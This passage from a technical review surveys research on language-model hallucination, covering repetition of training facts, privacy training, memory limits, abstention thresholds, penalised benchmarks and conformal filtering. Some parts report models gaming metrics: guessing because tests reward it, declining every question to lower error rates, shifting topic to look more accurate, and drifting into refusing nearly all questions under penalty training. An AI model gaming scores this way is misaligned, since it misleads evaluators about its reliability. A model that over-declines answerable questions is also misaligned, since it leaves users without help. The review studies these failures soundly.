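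Miao and Kearns first measured hallucination in models they had not altered. In bigram models trained on 10,000 film facts, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50% as the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100%. At a monofact rate of 100%, the theorem would require a perfectly calibrated generator to hallucinate at a rate close to 100%. If the theorem's premises held, the bigram models at that monofact rate must have had a miscalibration of at least 0.44, after a deduction of 0.06 for sampling error. Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration grew with the monofact rate, but they warn against treating the bound as an equation because the fitted coefficients varied widely with the type and size of the model.

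They then picked some training statements and added one to the count of every pair of neighbouring items in them. Doing this for 312 statements, about 6% of the sample, raised miscalibration and in some cases halved the hallucination rate. The effect vanished when they did it for all statements, since doubling every count leaves the probabilities unchanged. The paper is inconsistent about what happens in between. In its description of the method, hallucination at first rises along with miscalibration, while its results emphasise the fall.

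For a more realistic test, they fine-tuned T5 and GPT-2, two families of older and fairly small language models, on 10,000 invented biographies. Each biography gave a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job and employer in one of four wordings. They repeated a small part of the data during the last third of training in some runs and at the start in others. The table shows how hallucination changed in biographies that the models wrote freely.

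| Model | Repetition late | Repetition early | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small | Fell by about 40% | Little change | Little change |
| T5-Large | Fell | Little change | Little change |
| GPT-2 Medium and Large | Rose | Fell by 8–10% | Little change |

The 40% cut came from repeating 5% of the biographies ten times, in a training set with a monofact rate of 27.65%. Because the other biographies appeared only once, the repeated ones made up about a third of the examples in the final stage.

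Miao and Kearns also gave the models prompts such as a person's name followed by "birthday is" and counted wrong completions. In T5-Small, this error rate stayed roughly level after the repetition began, which is why they say the method doesn't harm accuracy. With ordinary training, however, the error rate kept falling while hallucination stayed high, so repetition prevented an improvement in accuracy.

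The theorem can't explain why the table shows the hallucination rate falling in T5 and rising in GPT-2. Raising miscalibration lowers the minimum hallucination rate, but the actual rate can still rise or fall above that minimum. Miao and Kearns suggest that the difference comes from architecture, since T5 processes its whole input in both directions and GPT-2 processes it only from left to right. This is a guess, because the comparison covers only two models from each family and the families also differ in their pretraining.

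Their explanation for the fall is more convincing. Repetition makes the model overconfident about some facts, so it draws less often from the uncertain claims, where rare truths and plausible falsehoods look alike. In Das and Srivastava's terms, it innovates less. But a free-writing model can do this just by changing what it writes about. Suppose 20% of a model's biographies are false, and it starts to spend 40% of its output on one true biography. Its hallucination rate falls to 12%, a 40% reduction, although it is no more accurate about any given person than before.

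Miao and Kearns recognise this danger and compare it to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Anthropic's model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified one internal feature. For a chatbot the problem is more basic, because the user chooses the subject. A model asked for a stranger's birthday can't avoid a mistake by writing about somebody else. The prompted error rate is therefore the better guide, and late repetition did not lower it below what ordinary training achieved.

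The experiments give developers a reason to reconsider removing every duplicate from their training data, though they don't show which duplicates to keep. Miao and Kearns repeated a random selection and suspect that repeating the facts seen only once would work better, but they have not tested this. They also don't know whether repetition harms tasks such as arithmetic, where a model has to learn a rule rather than memorise cases.

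### Miscalibration in the other direction

Some training methods spread probability more evenly instead of concentrating it. One is differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single training example and adds noise, so that the finished model reveals little about whether a given example was in the data. The parameter ε measures how much the model may reveal, so a smaller ε means stricter privacy. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned the open model GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles with and without differential privacy. They had the fine-tuned models write articles from titles and used another model to check each claim against the original article. The table gives the average share of supported claims.

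| Model | Articles on AI | Articles on science |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

The losses are small, and the one at ε = 16 on AI articles is not clearly significant. Human raters saw a larger gap. Among the better AI articles, the source supported 54% of the claims from the non-private model but only 32% of those from the model with ε = 16. VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that Google pre-trained with privacy, also did worse than its non-private counterparts.

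Ramesh and colleagues found that private training flattened the models' predictions, shifting probability from the right word to alternatives. This fits the idea that the direction of miscalibration matters. But they did not measure Mis, and private training would raise hallucination even without this flattening, because a private model learned a fact only after it recurred several times. Many facts in its training data were therefore effectively unseen.

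Better prediction didn't guarantee fewer errors either. On many science topics, the model with ε = 16 predicted the real article better than the non-private model did, yet more of what it wrote was unsupported.

### What a model loses when it stops innovating

A model that repeats only what it has read can't discover anything. Uzunoglu and colleagues turned the missing-mass argument around to study this loss. Each claim on their frontier of plausible unseen claims has a probability between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of being true. Let $\rho$ be the share of the model's unseen claims that fall outside the frontier. If the generator's groups never mix frontier claims with seen ones, then, leaving out small error terms,

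$$\alpha(1-\rho)\,(\hat m - \mathrm{Mis}) \;\le\; \text{expected discovery rate} \;\le\; \beta\,(\hat m + \mathrm{Mis})$$

where $\hat m$ is the monofact rate. Take $\hat m = 0.2$, $\alpha = 0.3$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.5$. A calibrated model makes discoveries in 3% to 10% of its output. With a miscalibration of 0.1, the range widens to between 1.5% and 15%. As with hallucination, the formula alone doesn't determine whether a miscalibrated model will discover more or less.

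To test the link with monofacts, they trained two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, on data with monofact rates from 0 to 100%. In the materials task, a model received chemical elements, the desired properties and the geometry of a crystal, and had to name the formula. The training data came from the November 2024 version of a database, and the test used formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 version. In the genetics task, a model had to find the one edit to a stretch of DNA that would produce a specified activity in three cell types.

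Discovery increased with the monofact rate in both tasks and both models. After training that included written reasoning, gpt-oss-20b named the right formula in at least one of 16 attempts for 21.3% of materials at a monofact rate of 0, 22.5% at 50% and 27.8% at 100%. A "monofact" here is a combination of elements that occurs once in the training data, not a single claim, so the increase could reflect more varied data. To check, Uzunoglu and colleagues fixed the number of different combinations and varied how many occurred once. Discovery still rose with the monofact rate, though the rate could only reach 40% in this design.

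For unseen materials from the 2024 database, a higher monofact rate brought more discoveries and more hallucinations, as the theory predicts. For the newer materials, 98% to 99% of the answers were absent from the training data whatever the monofact rate, so the extra discoveries replaced hallucinations. The theory concerns new material of the same kind as the training data, but the newer materials contain a noticeably different mix of elements. The scoring was also somewhat harsh in both tests, since the researchers accepted only the recorded formula and counted any other valid answer as a hallucination.

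Repetition made some models hallucinate less in Miao and Kearns's experiments, but here it removed the benefit of monofacts. When the researchers trained for three or five passes instead of one, discovery no longer rose with the monofact rate. The extra passes increased discovery when few combinations were unique and reduced it when most were.

### Hallucination from limited memory

Even a model that has seen every fact can hallucinate if it lacks the memory to store them all. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, assume a closed world in which every claim outside the training data counts as false, so missing information cannot cause hallucinations. Their theorem makes no assumption about calibration. The model must give facts high scores and all other claims low ones, and the logarithmic loss penalises its mistakes.

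Guo and Li prove that when facts are extremely rare among plausible claims, there is one best way to use a limited memory. The model gives every fact the same high score and most false claims a score of zero. It gives the remaining fraction $q$ of false claims the same high score as the facts. The memory this takes is

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{q} \ \text{ bits per fact}$$

This happens for much the same reason that checking a short fingerprint is less reliable than checking a whole document. If a model keeps a 10-bit fingerprint of each fact, a false claim matches by chance about once in 1,024 times. With a million facts and $10^{12}$ false claims, the model accepts nearly a billion falsehoods. To accept no more falsehoods than facts, it needs about 20 bits per fact.

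The shared score can even have perfect confidence calibration. If training presents facts and falsehoods equally often, the loss is lowest when the score is $1/(1+q)$, or 99.9% in this example, which is exactly the share of facts among the training cases that receive it. No adjustment of the scores can separate the accepted falsehoods from the facts.

Experiments came close to this optimum. Guo and Li trained very small networks to recognise 15,145 random strings of letters, and some strings outside the training set scored as high as those in it. They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B on 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The information in the model's scores exceeded the theoretical minimum for its error rates by 14% to 22% for both kinds of number. This supports Kalai and Vempala's suspicion that limited capacity, rather than missing information, causes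 models to invent references.

Limited memory doesn't necessarily force a model to accept falsehoods, though. With the same 10 bits per fact, the model in the example could store about 44% of the facts exactly and reject everything else. The logarithmic loss discourages this because it heavily penalises low scores for the forgotten facts. This option disappears only in the theorem's limit, where the number of false claims per fact grows without bound, and so does the memory needed to store each fact exactly. Outside that limit, whether a model forgets or hallucinates depends partly on what training rewards.

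### Truthful data and the wrong choice of model

*No Free Lunch* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2024) shows that a program can fail even when its training data is entirely true and one of the models available to it never hallucinates. In the paper's main example, claims are numbers between 0 and 1. The program has to choose between two models, one that produces random numbers from the lower half and one that does so from the upper half. In one possible world, every number in the lower half is true, but only a large finite set of numbers in the upper half is. In the other world, the halves are reversed.

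In both worlds, half of the training data comes from each half of the range, and the finite collection is so large that repeats are very unlikely. The data therefore looks the same in both, and the program can only guess which world it is in. If it guesses wrong, its hallucination rate is 100%, while the other model's rate is zero, because a random number almost never belongs to the finite collection.

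The example depends on limiting the program to two models. A program free to build its own could copy its training data and never hallucinate, but it would not generalise. Wu and colleagues prove that such a program can generalise without hallucinating if the true claims are known in advance to form a sufficiently simple set. They conclude that truthful data isn't enough without some prior knowledge of what facts look like. The 2024 theorem supports a similar conclusion, since its fifth premise removes that same knowledge.

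### Validity against breadth

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) studies a trade-off between validity, which means producing only valid strings, and breadth. The paper defines breadth as the ability to produce every valid string the generator has not seen. Breadth is a weaker requirement than generative calibration, because each valid string needs only a nonzero probability, not the correct one.

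Their work builds on a model by Kleinberg and Mullainathan called generation in the limit. An opponent secretly picks one set of valid strings from a known list of sets and reveals its members one by one. After each example, the generator must produce a valid string that the opponent has not yet revealed. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for any countable list, some algorithm makes only finitely many errors, though theirs achieves this by giving up breadth.

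Avoiding hallucination can mean leaving out most valid outputs. Suppose the valid set is either all positive integers or, for some $j$, the powers of two together with every integer up to $j$. The generator has seen 1 to 10, 16, 32 and 64. The number 11 may be valid, but if the set is the second kind and $j$ is 10, it is a hallucination. Generating only further powers of two is safe, but if all positive integers are valid, it omits almost all of them. More examples can't settle which set is valid, because any finite collection that fits all positive integers also fits the second kind of set for some $j$.

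Kalavasis and colleagues prove that for most lists of this kind, no generator that writes token by token can achieve both validity and full breadth. If one did, anybody could find out which strings are valid by checking which ones it can produce, and so identify the secret set from examples alone. Gold and Angluin had shown decades earlier that this is impossible for most lists. However, the result doesn't set a minimum share of false output, because a generator counts as invalid if it gives even one invalid string a tiny probability.

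Examples of invalid strings remove the obstacle. Given 11 as an invalid example, the generator can infer that $j$ is 10. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that with both valid and invalid examples, a generator can achieve both validity and breadth for every countable list. They see this as a reason why feedback in post-training may reduce hallucination without making a model repetitive. Das and Srivastava make the same point in their caveat.

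The trade-off depends on the definition of breadth. Kleinberg and Wei measure it by the share of valid strings that the generator eventually produces, counted along a fixed order. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) recount in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* that, by this measure, a generator for any countable list can eventually stop making errors and still cover half of the valid strings. No generator can guarantee more, because the opponent may reveal the other half first. For uncountable lists, Panigrahi and colleagues prove that some errors can be unavoidable. For every error rate above 0 and up to 100%, there is a list on which a generator can achieve that rate but no lower one.

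Even for countable lists, deadlines can force a choice between avoiding hallucination and covering the valid strings. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) counts a valid string only if the generator produces it in time, with earlier deadlines for simpler strings. For some lists, a generator that eventually stops hallucinating can then have no guaranteed coverage above zero. While the opponent reveals only powers of two, a cautious generator holds back other numbers, and the deadlines for 11, 13 and most others pass. If the generator may keep making errors at a rate that shrinks towards zero, it can again cover half of the valid strings, provided the deadlines grow faster than in proportion to a string's place in the order. The error rate must not shrink too quickly, however. If the string in place $i$ is due by step $i^2$, the required error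 rate after $t$ steps is on the order of $1/\sqrt{t}$, or roughly a thousand false strings in the first million.

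## Declining to answer when the score is low

A model that withholds its most doubtful claims makes fewer errors, and confidence calibration determines how many fewer. Suppose a model has a score for each claim it could make, states the claim if the score is at least some threshold $t$, and otherwise answers "I don't know" (IDK).

### A bound on the error rate

The rate of false claims equals average doubt plus average overconfidence. This is true of any subset of claims, including those the model states:

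$$\text{error rate among answers} = \mathbb{E}[1-Z \mid Z \ge t] + \mathbb{E}[Z-Y \mid Z \ge t]$$

The first term is at most $1-t$, because every stated claim has a score of at least $t$. The second term adds up the signed gaps between score and truth rate at scores of $t$ and above, and divides the total by the share answered. That total can't exceed the ECE, which adds up the gaps at all scores without their signs. Therefore

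$$\text{error rate among answers} \;\le\; (1-t) + \frac{\text{ECE}}{\text{share answered}}$$

In the earlier example of 1,000 claims with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, a threshold of 0.9 halves the number of answers. If the scores are calibrated, 50 of the 500 remaining claims are false, so the error rate drops from 33% to 10%. In the overconfident version, 100 of the 500 are false. The ECE is 0.05, so the bound is 0.1 + 0.05/0.5 = 20%, which equals the actual error rate because every answer scores exactly 0.9 and all the miscalibration is at that score. The bound is often loose. With calibrated scores and a threshold of 0.6, it is 40%, but only 170 of the 800 answers are false, or 21%.

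Dividing by the share answered makes the bound weaker for models that answer fewer questions. An ECE of 0.03 adds at most 6 percentage points if the model answers half of all questions, but it could add 60 points if the model answers only 5%. A low ECE over all claims is therefore weak evidence of calibration among the few claims with the highest scores. An engineer who plans to use a high threshold should directly measure the share of claims above it that are true.

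The bound limits errors but doesn't determine how many claims the model still states. If every claim in the example had a score of 0.67, the model would state all of them at any threshold up to 0.67 and none at a higher threshold. The number of claims a model can state at a low error rate depends on how well its scores separate true claims from false ones.

### Why calibrated models must hallucinate and can avoid it

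Withholding low-scoring claims leaves confidence calibration intact. The decision to answer depends only on the score, so the model states either all the claims with a given score or none of them, and their truth rate doesn't change:

$$\Pr[\text{true} \mid \text{score} = z,\ \text{answered}] = \Pr[\text{true} \mid \text{score} = z] = z \quad \text{for } z \ge t$$

A generator that declines to answer when the score is low is no longer calibrated, because the probability of the withheld claims moves to IDK. Almost any score threshold turns the calibrated birthday generator into the earlier cautious one, which makes no errors but has a threshold gap δ of 0.2.

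Kalai and Vempala's title says that calibrated models must hallucinate, while Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. These statements are compatible because the first is about models that make each claim as often as it appears in text. A model with calibrated confidence can avoid most hallucinations by declining to answer when its score is low, but its claims then no longer match those frequencies.

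The score must measure the model's confidence before it decides whether to answer. If a model always declines when its best guess has a 60% chance of being right, it gives that guess with probability zero, even though the score is still 0.6. How often a cautious model gives a particular answer is therefore no longer a usable confidence score.

### Why tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or IDK. An answer with probability $p$ of being right therefore earns $p$ points on average, so even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never optimal under this binary grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. The proof assumes only that the list of plausible answers is finite and contains a right one, which means at least one answer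 must have a positive chance of being right.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten influential benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for answering "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses another language model to grade replies on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user should get 3 or 4 points, and a fair reply with factual errors should get 5 or 6. A hallucination may therefore score higher than "I don't know".

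Two OpenAI models show how this affects rankings. The table gives their results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong | Right when told always to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 | 21.8% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 | 20.2% |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. Its lead disappears when the prompt tells both models to guess, so the lead comes from guessing more often. GPT-5-mini is also unreliable, since it was wrong 57% of the time when it did answer.

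### Penalties and confidence targets

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a right answer earns 1 point, IDK earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$, the expected score for answering is

$$p - L(1-p)$$

This is positive only if $p > L/(1+L)$. To make answering worthwhile exactly when $p > t$, the grader sets

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds. Their 2026 article has the correct value. It also describes an equivalent rule in which a right answer earns 1, IDK earns $t$ and a wrong answer earns 0.

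The best policy depends on the penalty. For the 1,000 claims with calibrated scores, the total points are:

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Penalty 0 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State every claim | 670 | 330 | 670 | 340 | −320 | −2,300 |
| State those scored 0.6 or more | 630 | 170 | 630 | 460 | 120 | −900 |
| State those scored 0.9 | 450 | 50 | 450 | 400 | 300 | 0 |
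| State nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that the prompt should state the penalty, as exam instructions do. Without a stated penalty, no imperfect model can be best for every grader, because a model that often declines to answer does worse when the penalty is low, and one that often guesses does worse when it is high. They also want to build stated penalties into the main benchmarks rather than into separate hallucination tests, which developers can ignore.

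Kalai and colleagues tested whether a simple remedy for hallucination looks worthwhile under different grading rules. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered each SimpleQA question twice and declined if they judged their two answers inconsistent. This lowered the accuracy of all four models (GPT-5's fell from 49% to 42%), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the remedy raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.28. When the prompt stated the grading rule, the remedy helped at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is weaker evidence because in that case the models picked the better of their two answers instead of declining.

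### Behavioural calibration

A model has behavioural calibration if, for every threshold $t$ it is given, it answers exactly when its probability of being right exceeds $t$. (The 2025 paper states this condition backwards in the sentence that introduces the term.) The model doesn't have to state a probability, and an auditor doesn't have to add up the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer, because the test uses only whether the model answered and whether its answers were right.

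Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into conditions that an auditor can check. The auditor asks the same questions at many thresholds, including zero, where the model should always answer. At each threshold:

- Of the questions the model answers, it should get at least a share $t$ right.
- Of the questions it declines, it should have got less than a share $t$ right at threshold zero.

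Both conditions follow from the definition if the model's probabilities are accurate, since the model answers only questions with a probability above $t$ and declines the rest. A model that never answers fails the second condition at low thresholds, and one that always answers fails the first at high thresholds. Wu and colleagues also require errors to become rarer as $t$ rises, and accuracy at threshold zero to be no lower than after ordinary training.

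*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) adds a check on individual questions. If a model's probabilities don't depend on the stated threshold, it can't decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one.

A model can pass all these checks and still be of little use. Suppose it gets 67% of questions right when it always answers. If it answers everything at thresholds below 0.67 and nothing above, it passes every check without distinguishing questions it is likely to get right from those it is likely to get wrong. The audit therefore also needs to measure usefulness, for example by the average score under the stated penalties.

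### Filtering claims with a guaranteed error rate

A long answer may contain many claims, so declining the whole answer because of one doubtful date wastes the rest. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) removes only the doubtful claims. Conformal prediction, the statistical method behind it, uses checked examples to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. For a target error rate $\alpha$, the procedure is:

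1. Collect $n$ held-out responses, split each into claims, score the claims and have people check which are true.
2. For each response, find the lowest threshold at which every claim scoring above it is true. This cutoff is the score of the highest-scoring false claim.
3. Sort the $n$ cutoffs and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the lowest.
4. In each new response, keep only the claims that score above this value.

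Suppose the cutoffs of nine held-out biographies are 0, 0.21, 0.30, 0.42, 0.48, 0.55, 0.63, 0.71 and 0.88, and the target is 20%. Since ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, the threshold is the eighth-smallest cutoff, 0.71. After filtering, a new biography is guaranteed to have at most a 20% chance of containing any false claim.

The proof uses the new biography's own cutoff, which is unknown. If the ten biographies are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely, the new cutoff is equally likely to have any rank among the ten cutoffs. It therefore has at least an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight. In that case it is no higher than the threshold, and everything the filter keeps is true.

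Unlike the bound with the ECE, this guarantee holds for any score, even an uncalibrated or random one, because the held-out responses measure how reliable the score is. A poor score gives some false claims high values, which raises the threshold and removes more text. A lower target error rate also requires a larger held-out set, with at least 19 responses for a 5% rate and at least 99 for a 1% rate.

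The filter can remove much of the text because its guarantee applies to whole responses. Suppose each response has ten claims with calibrated scores, five at 0.9, three at 0.6 and two at 0.2, and at most 15% of responses may contain a false claim after filtering. If errors are independent, the five claims at 0.9 are all true in only 0.9⁵ = 59% of responses, so the threshold has to rise to 0.9 and the filter deletes everything. If the errors at 0.9 always occur together, as when a model confuses two people with the same name, only 10% of responses have a false claim among those five, and the filter can usually keep half the text.

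Several later methods try to keep more of the response. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) adjusts the scores to each prompt before applying one threshold, so that hard prompts don't make the threshold too strict for easy ones. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) steers the model towards responses with high-scoring claims instead of deleting claims afterwards. It reports much more useful text at the same level of factuality, especially when claims depend on one another. Deleting one step of a mathematical argument, for instance, can leave the next step without support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as true.

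Mohri and Hashimoto point out that the guarantee is an average over both prompts and possible held-out sets. A filter that meets a 10% target overall may fail far more often on medicine than on geography. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian and colleagues, 2024) extends the guarantee to chosen groups of prompts, as multicalibration does. The error rate also depends on which held-out set is used. With 99 responses and a 10% target, the true error rate typically differs from the target by about 3 percentage points, and reusing the same set does not reduce this difference.

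### Error and abstention rates in 2026

Some benchmarks now penalise errors. The best known is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which tests factual recall across several fields, including law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer does not change the score. Each error therefore carries a penalty of 1, so answering raises the expected score when confidence is above 50%.

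Artificial Analysis (2025), the testing company that runs it, reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero when the benchmark launched in November 2025. In the current ranking, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. These scores understate the progress, because in October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

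If the model answers 79% of questions correctly and its net score is 67, it answers about 12% wrongly and declines or only partly answers the remaining 9%. About 13% of its full answers are therefore wrong. But of the questions it fails to get right, it answers more than half wrongly instead of declining. At a penalty of 9, the same answers would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, which is worse than declining every question. This isn't a fair test, because a model that knew the penalty might have declined more often.

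An earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.1 a net score of 43 and an accuracy of 67%, which implies 24% wrong answers and, again, about 9% declined or partial answers. The question set may have changed between the two rankings. Even so, the newer model seems to make fewer errors mainly because it has more factual knowledge, not because it declines more often.

Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right. The hallucination rate used so far is instead a share of the claims a model makes. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's measure, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, comes next at 8%, and MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate in the earlier ranking, at 1%. Models this small can answer few of the questions correctly, so they can reach such rates only by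 declining nearly all the rest.

### Whether stated thresholds change behaviour

The proposal to state a penalty in the prompt assumes that models respond to it. Kalai and colleagues tested four frontier models on SimpleQA and found that the models generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so a program that always says IDK, and therefore scores zero, would have beaten them.

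Other tests found almost no response to penalties. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave ten models penalties from 0.1 to 100 on three sets of questions. Abstention hardly changed, even on Humanity's Last Exam, where the models were usually wrong. Telling the models to use their own confidence when deciding whether to answer made little difference. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested 11 frontier models with a 100-point penalty for wrong answers and describe them as "penalty-blind". The choice of questions may explain some of the disagreement with Kalai and colleagues, who used only short factual questions. None of these experiments included the leading models of late 2026.

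Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, withholding every answer whose stated confidence was too low for the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, this improved the scores of all ten models at penalties of 10 and above. GPT-5-mini's rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. All ten scores still stayed below zero. The bound would lead us to expect this, because the models' ECEs ranged from 0.47 to 0.85, and thresholding can't help much when stated confidence is this inflated.

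Models decline to answer more often when they are less confident, but they use their own threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) studied GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain and no stated threshold. The model was as likely to abstain as to answer when its calibrated confidence was about 77%.

Moon's experiments show that an auditor can easily mistake a response to the prompt's wording for a response to the threshold. The experiments covered 12 versions of four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without the line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5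 points, when it should have raised it. On up to 40% of questions, a model made a pattern of decisions that no fixed set of probabilities could justify.

The models' poor knowledge of their own accuracy can't fully explain this. In a further test, Moon told the models the probability that their answer was right, stated the rule and asked whether to give the answer. Their response to the threshold averaged 0.04, on a scale from 0 for ignoring the rule to 1 for following it. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, so the figures may not carry over, but the method would work on any model.

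### Training a model to follow a threshold

Wu and colleagues tried to teach the rule by putting a random threshold in each training prompt and applying the matching penalty, but the model abstained about equally often at every threshold, and too often even at zero.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to the training algorithm, which samples several attempts at one question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If half the attempts are right and half are wrong, the rewards are 1 and −1 when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, and 1 and −9 when it is 9. After both steps, each pair becomes 1 and −1, so the model receives the same signal whatever the threshold. Only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserve any difference,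 and such groups were rare.

He and colleagues removed the division. Large penalties then made training unstable, so they gradually scaled down the rewards for high thresholds without changing the point at which answering is better than abstaining. As the stated target rose from 10% to 90%, a model with 4 billion parameters increased its abstention rate from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. The shortfall was largest on obscure facts. On SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, accuracy was on average 38 percentage points below the target, and a model with 30 billion parameters did little better.

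Training with penalties can also make a model decline too often. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses a model that starts out answering nearly everything and loses points by doing so. The paper finds that training lowers the probability of answering at all, and that the signal that could raise it again fades as that probability approaches zero. The model drifts ever more slowly towards answering nothing, instead of learning which questions to decline. It can still recover, but only after an extremely long time.

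Wu and colleagues had more success when they trained the model to state its confidence and let a program apply the threshold. This is closely related to the penalties. Suppose the model states confidence $q$, and the program answers at every threshold up to $q$ and declines at every threshold above it. Put the scores on a scale where a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and IDK $2t-1$. With $Y=1$ for a right answer and $Y=0$ for a wrong one, the average over all thresholds is

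$$\int_0^q (2Y-1)\,dt + \int_q^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2qY - q^2 = Y-(q-Y)^2$$

This is the same reward for correctness and calibration that Damani and colleagues used, so rewarding calibrated confidence is equivalent to grading the model under every threshold at once.

### Lost answers, shifted prompts and gamed scores

Abstention withholds true claims along with false ones. In the 1,000-claim example, a threshold of 0.9 removes 280 false claims but also 220 true ones. Plain instructions to decline can be much more wasteful. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models to say "I don't know" when uncertain about questions on obscure facts. GPT-5 mini then answered only 29% of the questions, and Llama-3-8B answered 0.2%. GPT-5 mini's error rate among answers fell from 53% to 22%, but it withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right.

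More specific instructions lose fewer right answers. When Zong and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini for a confidence score, told it the payoffs and added principles of honest assertion, it answered 56% of the questions and kept 81% of its right answers. The payoffs were 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for declining, so answering had the higher expected payoff only above 70% confidence. Yet 36% of the answers were wrong, whereas a model with calibrated confidence that followed the payoffs would get at most 30% wrong. Withholding the answers with the lowest stated confidence instead, with the same share of questions answered, gave a slightly lower error rate of 32%.

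Whether the lost answers matter depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Stating all 1,000 claims is best with no penalty, but with a penalty of 3 it loses 320 points, while using the strict threshold gains 300. Better discrimination reduces the number of lost answers at any penalty, as does looking up an answer before declining to give one.

Choosing a threshold is harder when users' questions differ from those used for calibration, because the scores may be less reliable on the new questions. Moon recalibrated a score on trivia questions and applied the threshold outside the model. On PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts, this did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than the plain "I abstain" instruction, even though the model's behavior under that instruction had barely changed with the threshold. Mohri and Hashimoto warn that a drastic change in inputs can also void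 the guarantee of conformal filtering. Developers can keep checking samples of recent answers and adjust the threshold, or set separate thresholds for different topics. This corrects for a shift only after it has shown up in the checked answers, and no method based on past data can guarantee a given error rate on arbitrary new questions.

Any single measure of caution is easy to game. A model can lower its error rate by declining every question, as the tiny models' results suggest. Calibration error can be gamed too, since Kalai and colleagues note that it is zero for a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence. Penalizing wrong answers only partly fixes the problem of declining everything, because a model that does so scores zero, which still beats an overconfident model's negative score. Evaluators can make gaming harder by testing several penalties, including a penalty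 of zero, where declining earns nothing and every right answer counts. They can also ask for a best guess after each abstention, as Zong and colleagues did, to see whether the model declined the questions it would have got wrong.

Stated penalties make tests fairer, but users rarely state a threshold when they ask a question. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that some tests should leave the penalty unstated and check whether a model can judge the stakes itself. An invented meaning for an abbreviation usually does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. A chatbot with one fixed threshold will either decline too many questions like the first or answer too many like the second.
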